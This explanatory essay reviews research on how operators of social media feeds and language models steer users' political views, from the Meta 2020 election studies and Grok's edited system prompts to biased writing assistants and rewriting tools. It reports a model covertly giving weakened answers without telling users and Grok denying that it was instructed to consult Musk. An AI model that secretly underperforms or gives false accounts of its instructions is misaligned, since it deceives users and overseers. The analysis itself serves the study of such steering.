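Mock search engines can't show what happens when people use a familiar service for months. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics change the feeds of consenting users. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some of them a chronological feed. Other teams removed reshared posts or cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. According to Iyer's *A Primer on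 the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Meta had advertised the research to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 193,880 agreed to take part.

The chronological feed greatly changed what people saw. On Facebook, it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. People also spent much less time on both platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. The researchers looked especially at affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other. In all three Facebook experiments, the estimated effect was smaller than 0.03 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the population past only about 1 per cent of other people.

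Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, said they did not know why. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) quotes them suggesting that the experiment was too short, that the platforms had already been around too long, or that people had many other sources of information. Iyer adds that the friends of people with a chronological feed still used the ranked one, which could influence what they posted. An experiment that changes one person's feed but no one else's would also miss any influence that reaches that person through politicians, newspapers or relatives who use Facebook.

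The later dispute was about the feed that Guess and colleagues used as their comparison. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ordinary feed, which staff called "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used another Meta dataset to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy content fell by about 24 per cent around that time. The original study had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Much of that difference may have come from measures that Meta later withdrew.

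This objection seriously weakens any claim that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding on attitudes much less, since nobody has shown that attitudes would have changed if Meta had left the feed alone. It also exposes a weakness in all research of this kind. As Bagchi and colleagues point out, a company that knows researchers are watching could change its algorithm to look better. Michael Wagner, the independent academic the project asked to observe it, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

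### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by working without the company. X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so in the summer of 2023 the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the experiment.

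The researchers could test something the Meta studies had not, because about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Of these 1,206 people, some now switched the algorithm on for the first time in a while, or perhaps ever. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
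- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. People who switched the algorithm off did not change significantly, as in the Meta experiment. Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect party loyalty or affective polarisation.

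The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. A browser extension recorded what the two feeds showed the same users. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the ranked one, while posts from news organisations made up 26.7 per cent of the chronological feed and 11.3 per cent of the ranked one. People who switched the algorithm on started to follow more conservative activists, and those activists would still be in their feeds after they switched it off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

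If this is right, experiments that only switch an algorithm off will underestimate its influence. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control, and may react differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the difference between switching on and switching off. The group that switched the algorithm on was also fairly small, and the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for the effect on views of the Trump investigations, for example, runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points.

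Later work found that a feed can also change affective polarisation if someone designs the ranking for that purpose. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange volunteers' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds, again without the companies' help. The experiment had 9,386 participants and ran for six months around the 2024 US election. It tested five rankings, which made changes such as promoting posts likely to interest both parties or adding news from reliable sources. Participants did not know which ranking they had. On average, the rankings reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, narrowing the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This is small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year in recent decades.

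The rankings cut time on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and raised time on X by 19 seconds. So an operator could push users' political feelings in a chosen direction at little commercial cost, at least on desktop computers.

### An owner's choice or a side effect

These findings don't prove that anyone at X decided to make its users more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm had favoured right-wing content since its introduction in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed. If posts by conservative activists drew more reactions, a ranking that favours posts with more reactions would promote them without any political instruction.

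Owners can also intervene on purpose. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter engineers had changed the system to show Musk's posts to far more people, after one of his posts drew fewer views than one by President Biden. Meta's break-glass measures were also deliberate, although many people would approve of their purpose. In both cases the operator adjusted the ranking to promote or suppress a chosen kind of post, and an ordinary user could not have seen the adjustment.

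The difference matters for blame, just as it did with the bank's pension assistant. Secretly boosting the owner's posts may well be manipulation, but an accidental tilt is harder to call that unless the company learns of it and keeps it for profit. The user sees the same posts in either case. Outsiders can record a feed and measure how far it tilts, but to find out why, they would need the company's code, records of changes and internal messages, which they rarely have legal access to. The public still doesn't know the timing and exact effects of most of the 63 changes Meta made in 2020.

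### From choosing text to writing it

The operator of an LLM intermediary has much the same power as the operator of a feed, since changing one setting can affect millions of people. Shifts of a few percentage points would be hard for any of them to notice but could decide an election. The incentive to change users could also carry over from feeds. If a company trains a chatbot by rewarding it for keeping people coming back, the model could earn that reward by making users more dependent or more extreme, even if nobody intended it.

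The main difference between a feed and a language model is that a feed selects text that other people wrote. An operator who wants to promote a tariff through a feed has to find posts that support it, and those posts carry their authors' names. A language model can write a new argument for each reader, answer their objections and leave out whatever doesn't help. A slanted feed is also easier to measure. Gauthier and colleagues could compare two feeds because X let users switch between them, and could count the conservative posts in each. A chatbot usually has no neutral setting to compare with, and its slant may lie in the emphasis of a single sentence. However, users can usually save and reread a conversation, whereas a feed changes every time they open it.

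The numbers from feeds and search engines can't be applied directly to chatbots. Political posts in a feed compete with holiday photos and football for attention, while someone who asks a chatbot about a tariff has a reason to read the answer. That could make a chatbot more influential. But product placement alone did little in an experiment with a shopping chatbot, even though a high position in search results can change people's choices.

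*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes an experiment that falls between the two. About 210 people used a search engine with a biased ranking, and a similar number used the same ranking with a biased answer in a box above it. By Epstein and Robertson's measure, the shift towards the favoured candidate was 44.1 per cent without the box and 48.7 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who had the box opened fewer of the pages below it, which they could have used to check the answer. They opened 3.35 on average, compared with 4.25 for people without the box.

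## How an operator sets the direction of a model's answers

The operator of a chatbot can change what it writes in at least five ways. Roughly from least to most effort, the operator can edit the system prompt, change which sources the software retrieves, block or weaken certain answers, fine-tune the model, or choose the text that the model learns from. Retraining takes much longer than a prompt edit, which takes minutes, but it changes only the model's weights and so leaves no written instruction that somebody might find.

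### Editing the system prompt

When an operator edits the system prompt, users can normally notice only through the answers. The best-documented case is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that people on X can question by tagging it in a post. Its prompts have repeatedly become public, and Musk publicly complains about its answers.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line appeared in the reasoning that Grok displayed before its answer, in a transcript printed by etn.se. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone. According to Nolan (2025), *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, he also said that xAI removed it once people pointed it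 out and that Musk was not involved. Babuschkin took the episode as evidence that the system was working, because xAI let users see its prompts. He had a point, but few other operators let users see theirs.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, the disputed claim that white farmers there are the targets of racial killings. It did so in replies about a streaming service's new name, cuts to Medicaid and a baseball player's salary. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", made to the prompt at about 3.15 that morning, that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not say who was responsible. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that Musk, who is from South Africa, often shares similar claims. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. xAI promised to publish its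 prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

People noticed this instruction because Grok raised the subject in answers to unrelated questions. If Grok had raised it only when someone asked about South Africa, most readers would have had no reason to suspect an instruction.

Musk's complaints continued that summer. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his own concerns, according to WBUR (2025). In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes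 an answer soon afterwards that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Within days, Grok was also praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" line, but restored it on 15 July.

### Replaying Grok's old prompts

The New York Times tested how much these edits had changed Grok's politics. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through xAI's programming interface. Each time, they supplied a system prompt that xAI had previously used. This method separates the effect of the instructions from the effect of retraining, as long as the underlying model stays the same.

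When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the 16 May prompt declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the 6 July prompt, it said that data associated the left with more violent incidents, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Between those two dates, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" for an answer that called right-wing violence deadlier, and promised a fix.

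According to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right by 11 July, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* describes how the answers also swung briefly to the left across the board just after the posts about Hitler, before xAI reversed the change within days.

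The answers moved in both directions, which suggests that a prompt has a strong but imprecise effect. An instruction to distrust the media doesn't specify a position on abortion, so the model has to fill one in from its training. xAI also sold businesses a version without these editorial instructions, and its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the tilt in the public version, though forty-one questions are too few to determine exactly how much.

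A more specific instruction should give an operator better control. Tsirtsis and colleagues added prefixes expressing a range of ideological viewpoints to the system prompts of models that rewrite posts, and the models' tilts moved in the expected directions. As the prefixes became more conservative, the tilt in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed.

### One line in "Explain this post"

An instruction can also bias answers on a subject it never mentions. X's "Explain this post" button uses Grok to write context for posts. Its published instructions include four guidelines for a good explanation. Tsirtsis and colleagues used them to rebuild the feature through xAI's programming interface, with web search and X search turned on.

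The sample was 78 posts about abortion, 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life, each from a different account. Grok explained each post five times, using three bullet points each time, which produced 1,170 claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then judged whether each claim supported abortion, opposed it or was neutral.

For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported the post's stance and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4 per cent opposed it. The researchers call the difference between the two rates of support the "support bias", which would be zero if Grok backed both kinds of post equally often. They estimated it at 0.24, or 24 percentage points in favour of pro-life posts, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.38.

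To find the cause, they removed the guidelines one at a time and reran the test. The only one that significantly increased the bias was "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang, which Musk uses for a chatbot free of liberal dogma.) This line added 0.20 to the support bias, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.28. Without it, the bias was too small to distinguish from zero. A guideline asking for scientific studies made Grok take sides more often, but without the same lopsided effect.

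The sample is small and narrow. All 78 posts date from 2016 and concern a single topic, and 1,170 claims about them are much weaker evidence than claims about 1,170 different posts would be. The statistical model accounts for this, which is partly why the interval is so wide. The judge, GPT-5.4, is another weakness because it may be biased about what counts as a neutral statement. The researchers guided it with five labelled examples of each kind, but one of the anti-abortion examples appears twice.

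Bias in the judge could have distorted the figure of 0.24, but it is less likely to explain the change of 0.20, because the same judge assessed the claims written with and without the line. The posts were also the same in both conditions. The finding that this line caused most of the tilt is therefore better supported than the estimate of the tilt.

### Choosing the sources

An operator can also change what the software finds without changing its instructions, for example by adding a list of preferred sites to the search tool. This takes little more time than editing a prompt. The only sign visible to the user is the list of links under the answer, if there is one.

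Before the US midterm elections of 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 races. It gave them web search and told them to name one candidate without hedging. It asked about each race three times, with these results, according to 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Total answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Chose a Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
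| Chose a Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Chose someone else | 13 | 24 |

News reports said that GPT picked Democrats 97 per cent of the time and Grok picked Republicans 92 per cent of the time, but those figures leave out refusals and minor candidates. Across all answers, GPT picked Democrats 75 per cent of the time and Grok picked Republicans 66 per cent of the time, which is still lopsided. Both models often picked against the likely winner. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

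Grok's sources probably strongly influenced its choices. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 per cent. They also included non-partisan sites such as Ballotpedia. Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* attributes the tilt in both models to the sources and topics they selected. When Convovo switched search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43.

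However, this follow-up changed two things at once, and it's impossible to tell from a refusal which candidate Grok would have picked with different sources. A model also writes its own search queries, so a leaning in its weights can lead it to slanted pages even if the operator has set no preference.

OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Both companies' consumer apps did refuse to answer the question. The objection is fair for ChatGPT, but other companies build products on the same interface and may not know everything that shapes the answers. The researchers found that some Grok requests contained extra instructions that the sender couldn't see, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

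An operator can even write the sources that models consult. xAI's model writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that other AI systems also use. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with those on Wikipedia. For nine in ten Republicans, the Grokipedia version read as if a more conservative author had written it. For Democrats, this was true of only about half.

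Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, more conservative politicians had biographies that seemed more conservative. The slope was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, so the most liberal politicians' biographies were further left on Grokipedia. This pattern is odder than a simple preference for Republicans. Republicans whose races had attracted money from Musk's political action committee got no extra help, so a search for favours to the owner's allies would have missed the tilt.

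### Refusing, or quietly answering worse

Operators can add filters that check a request or a draft answer and then block it, replace it or send it to another model. Building and testing a filter is more work than editing a prompt, but it doesn't require retraining the main model. An open refusal is the clearest sign of any of these methods, because the user learns that the subject is restricted and can look elsewhere.

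A filter can also work without the user's knowledge. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model openly redirected some questions about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model, but it gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed the weakening in a paragraph of a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers found the paragraph within hours and called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

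Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping people who would break its terms, not to change anyone's opinions. But an operator could use the same method to make a model give weak arguments for a policy the operator opposes, and users would probably conclude that the case for the policy was weak. Critics learned of Anthropic's restriction from its own document, but an operator with worse motives would not have disclosed it.

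### Fine-tuning and state censorship

Fine-tuning requires example answers or ratings, computing power and usually days or weeks of work, but it makes the leaning part of the model, so the operator needs no instruction that could leak. Anthropic showed a related method in 2024 when it found the parts of its Claude model that represent the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. When asked how to spend $10, the altered model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. A political leaning installed this way would be much less obvious.

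Chinese law gives developers a reason to build in political limits. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), which summarises an East Asia Forum article, reports that rules from 2023 require any model open to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a state security review. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, refused or deflected about 85 per cent of prompts on subjects politically sensitive in China.

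A company can satisfy such rules with a filter on its website, but that filter doesn't apply when somebody downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. The East Asia Forum article reports that censorship in DeepSeek's models persists even then, so at least part of it must be in the weights. An operator in another country who builds a product on such a model can therefore pass on the restrictions without writing any of them.

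In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published a test of models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. The models gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 per cent of cases, and otherwise repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Aleph Alpha picked topics that such models tend to avoid, so the figures don't describe the models' answers to everyday questions. Users who are refused an answer about the Tiananmen Square massacre know that something is missing, but they may believe the official account if they get that instead.

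Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, found more mixed results. He asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions in several languages, and varied what the models knew about the person asking. Some Chinese models criticised the government. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. Models made under the same law evidently differ quite a lot, so the country of origin is a poor guide to how a particular model will answer.

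Further training can also weaken or remove these limits. On 31 October 2026, the company Interpretic AI released a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with the censorship removed, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Interpretic also measured the censorship in the original model, and releasing an uncensored version gave it an interest in finding a lot. Nobody had independently repeated its measurements by 1 November.

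### Choosing the training data

The slowest and most expensive way to steer a model's answers is to change the text it learns from in its main training. This can mean training a new model over months, and users cannot see what the developer included or left out. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite work by Maarten Buyl and others, who found that models tend to reflect the ideologies that prevail where their developers are based. This need not be deliberate, since developers in different places also use different languages, texts and human raters.

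Developers increasingly train models on other models' answers because it is cheap. Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, describes research in which a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers could leave out some of the same things on sensitive subjects. An American company that trains a model this way to save money could unintentionally reproduce part of Beijing's censorship. It might never find out, because it would have to ask the model about the right subjects and notice what the answers omitted.

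### Working out whether anyone meant it

The strongest evidence of deliberate steering in these cases comes from public statements and written instructions. Musk objected to particular answers and promised to change them, and xAI then changed the prompt in ways that matched his complaints. Chinese developers work under a law that requires certain political values.

The posts praising Hitler look more like carelessness. xAI presumably only wanted blunter answers, but it put a vague instruction into a public product without finding out what the instruction would do. The line in "Explain this post" is harder to classify. It shows that X wanted Grok to challenge mainstream views, but X also asked for objectivity in the same line and didn't mention abortion. Nobody outside the company knows whether X tested the line on that subject.

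A model's visible reasoning may not show whether its operator set the direction of its answers. In July 2025, users saw Grok 4 search for Musk's posts before answering some contested questions, including which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. On the New York mayoral election, it wrote that one candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. When asked whether it was programmed to consult Musk, Grok answered no, but this is weak evidence because models often give false accounts of their own instructions. Someone may have instructed Grok to follow its owner, or it may have learned to do so in training.

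GPT's preference for Democrats could well be unintended. Nobody has found an instruction to favour them, and models from several developers share many political leanings. But OpenAI has now seen Convovo's results, and X can see which line tilts its explanations of posts about abortion. Both companies are in the same position as the bank after somebody reported its assistant's tilt.

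## Writing suggestions and rewritten posts

An operator's choices can spread further when a model helps people write than when it answers their questions. A slanted writing tool may change what the writer thinks and then what the writer's readers think, and those readers will usually take the text for the view of a friend or colleague. The two common kinds of tool are autocomplete, which suggests the next words as someone types, and rewriting tools, which return a new version of a finished draft.

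### Autocomplete with an opinion

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing, and they could accept it word by word. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to argue in one group that social media is good, and in the other that it is bad.

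This took only two hidden instructions. The first came before the participant's text and told the model which side to explain. But when a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model took that side too, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86 per cent of the complete sentences the model suggested took the intended side. The company that makes an email program could insert the same two instructions, and its users would see only the suggestions.

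Either assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence in the finished post took its side. Some of this was laziness, since the people who finished fastest were the most affected. But people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still wrote clearly different posts. On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any of the model's words, and accepted only 11.5 per cent of sentences whole.

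The assistants also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved people about as far the other way. Both effects were around 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population past about 8 per cent of others.

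Few participants noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Only 10 per cent of those who probably agreed with it said its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30 per cent of those who probably disagreed. Participants took the survey minutes after writing, so the shift may have faded by the next day. Jakesch and colleagues had also picked a topic on which few people have entrenched views.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) studied the second problem in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total, on topics including the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms and voting rights, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. Attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by almost half a point on a five-point scale, as if about half the participants had moved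 one step, for instance from being unsure about the death penalty to mildly supporting it. Most participants again noticed neither the bias nor its influence on them, and attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

### Why suggestions change minds

The assistant didn't influence people only by suggesting good arguments they hadn't thought of. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this by showing some participants the same suggestions as static text, which had less influence than the assistant.

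Another possibility is that people adopt a view because they have written it down. Psychologists have long argued that people partly infer what they think from what they have done, so someone who has just written that social media brings people together may conclude that they believe it. The comparison with static text supports this explanation, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues interpret it that way. But people may simply pay more attention to a sentence that appears in the middle of their own text than to a block of someone else's. People who accepted no suggestions also shifted toward the assistant's view, even though they had not written down its sentences. They should have been hard to persuade, because in the 2023 experiment people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions.

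The suggestions may instead influence which ideas come to mind. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people right after they wrote with an opinionated assistant, and played back a recording of each session to help them remember. Many had started checking whether they agreed with the suggested sentence instead of working out what they thought. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the assistant's cheerful suggestions and argued against them, so the assistant still influenced what that person wrote about.

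Participants felt in control because they could delete anything. One said the assistant hadn't influenced him, since he had rejected some of its suggestions. But none of them could choose which ideas it offered. As with the bank's missing fees, every suggestion may be true, and the slant comes from the selection.

Bhat and colleagues then analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 of the roughly 250 seconds that people spent writing, at least 37 seconds longer than ordinary pauses would explain. People with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it, even excluding the suggested words they accepted. This correlation alone is weak evidence of influence, because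 the model continues whatever the user has already started to write about. The difference between the groups is much better evidence, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random.

The data best support the explanation that suggestions change what comes to mind, because it accounts for the effect on people who reject every suggestion as well as on people who accept them. Writing the ideas down probably strengthens the effect. This explanation would also account for why so few people notice the influence. Someone who has just spent four minutes thinking of their own examples of online bullying has real reasons for a gloomier view of social media, and may not remember that the assistant brought up bullying.

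### Warnings

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they used it and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the effect, which suggests that not knowing about the bias wasn't the only reason people were influenced.

Warnings have also failed when a model writes the whole text. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, gave 669 people an AI-written version of their opinion to edit. Some first had to acknowledge a pop-up warning, among other things, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Those who saw the warning edited the text no more often than those who didn't, and were just as likely to prefer it to their own.

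Warnings do work in some other tasks. In three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified items with the help of a biased AI system. Those told that it made errors copied its bias less, although in one experiment they still followed its wrong suggestions while it was assisting them. Telling people that ChatGPT leans towards the opposing party also makes it less persuasive in conversation, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

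The difference may be that people in those tasks have something definite to reject. They can look at an item again and see that the AI's label is wrong, or recognise an opponent's argument in a debate. A writing suggestion is often reasonable, and a general warning doesn't help the writer work out which ideas they would have had without the suggestion.

### When a model rewrites a finished post

A rewriting tool starts from an opinion the user has already put into words, so it should have less room to steer the user. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine models from five families with ordinary requests such as "Improve the following post". The models rewrote Twitter posts on six topics and turned single-sentence arguments on eight topics into posts (13 topics in all, since both sets included abortion). The system prompt always told the model to keep the user's voice and meaning.

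The researchers built classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), then subtracted the score before rewriting from the score afterwards. Random mistakes would average out to about zero, but the differences did not, except for a few combinations of model and topic. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, tilted posts in favour of feminism, abortion, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism.

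Sometimes a model reversed the post. One sarcastic Twitter user called cracking summer ice alarming and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B, a French model, returned a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice with the hashtag "ClimateAction". Reversals went mostly in one direction, as these rates for two of the models show:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against to in favour (per cent) | Gemma 3 12B, in favour to against (per cent) | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to in favour (per cent) | GPT-5.6 Luna, in favour to against (per cent) |
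|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Abortion | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test, did much better than Gemma, but it still turned almost one in five posts against feminism into posts in favour of it. Tsirtsis and colleagues left such reversals out of their main analysis because few users would publish a post that contradicts their own view. The tilts they report are therefore smaller changes that keep the post on the user's side and are harder to spot.

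The measurements are imperfect. The classifiers put about 87 per cent of the original Twitter posts on the correct side, and they may score a clearly written post as more extreme than a muddled one expressing the same opinion. But clearer writing should make posts on both sides score as more extreme, so it doesn't easily explain a shift towards one side.

Part of the tilt may come from politeness, since some of the original posts were offensive and a polite version of an insult is a weaker attack. This could explain why the models tended to tilt posts against atheism even though they wrote favorable statements about it when asked directly. One post that mocked the resurrection was rewritten as a tribute to the lasting influence of Jesus. Across all models and topics, a model's stated opinion correlated only moderately with its tilt (0.41). An auditor who only asked a model for its views could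 therefore get the direction of its edits wrong.

### What people do with the rewritten version

The study by Tsirtsis and colleagues included no human users who could have corrected the text. Röttger and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals, then gave them versions written by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT models from 2025. Participants could edit each AI version until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23 per cent of the AI versions, usually slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own paragraph in 63 per cent of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better.

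Another group read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, they judged the writers of the AI versions to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. All three models had much the same effect. When asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make them seem more extreme, the writers answered 35 out of 100 on average. So people approve changes that they say they don't want, probably because those changes come with clearer writing.

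The operator can't easily fix this with an instruction. When Röttger and colleagues told the models about the problem and asked them to preserve the writer's stance, the distortion fell only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance. In a more elaborate method, software generated several versions, predicted how extreme each would seem to readers, and chose the one closest to the writer's own text. This cut the distortion to 3.4 points, but writers then preferred the AI version in 49 per cent of cases, down from 59 per cent, so making the tool more faithful may also make it less popular.

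Heavy use of a model can also make writing more neutral. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. Extensive use was associated with an increase of nearly 70 per cent in essays that took no side. However, participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a strong view may have relied on it more.

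Abdulhai and colleagues also gave three models student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, with an expert's comments, and asked for various kinds of revision. The models changed the essays' meaning even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". A Claude model changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which is close to the opposite. The expert's comments may have prompted some of the changes, but are very unlikely to have prompted this one.

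A tool can make people seem more extreme and favour one side at the same time. If it moves a paragraph from 70 to 77 on a 100-point scale and an opposing one from 30 to 26, both writers look more extreme, and the average rises from 50 to 51.5. Röttger and colleagues measured the distance from the middle, and Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the direction of the shift.

### How small tilts add up

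A tilt of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 would hardly matter in a single post. But if a million people use the same tool, random errors almost cancel out in the average, while the tilt remains. Random errors of around 0.2 in each post would shift the average by only about 0.0002, compared with 0.06 from the tilt.

The effect can then grow as people read one another's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this by adding a rewriting tool to a standard model of social influence by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1, and updates it in each round:

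*new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in friends' posts*

Here λ (lambda) is stubbornness, the weight people give to their starting opinion. The average counts some friends more than others, depending on how much influence they have. Without the tool, each post expresses its author's actual opinion. With the tool, it expresses this instead:

*opinion in the post = m × author's opinion + (1 − m) × ν*

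The number m is how much of the author's opinion remains after the rewriting. The tool leaves only one opinion unchanged, its neutral point ν (nu), and pulls all others towards it.

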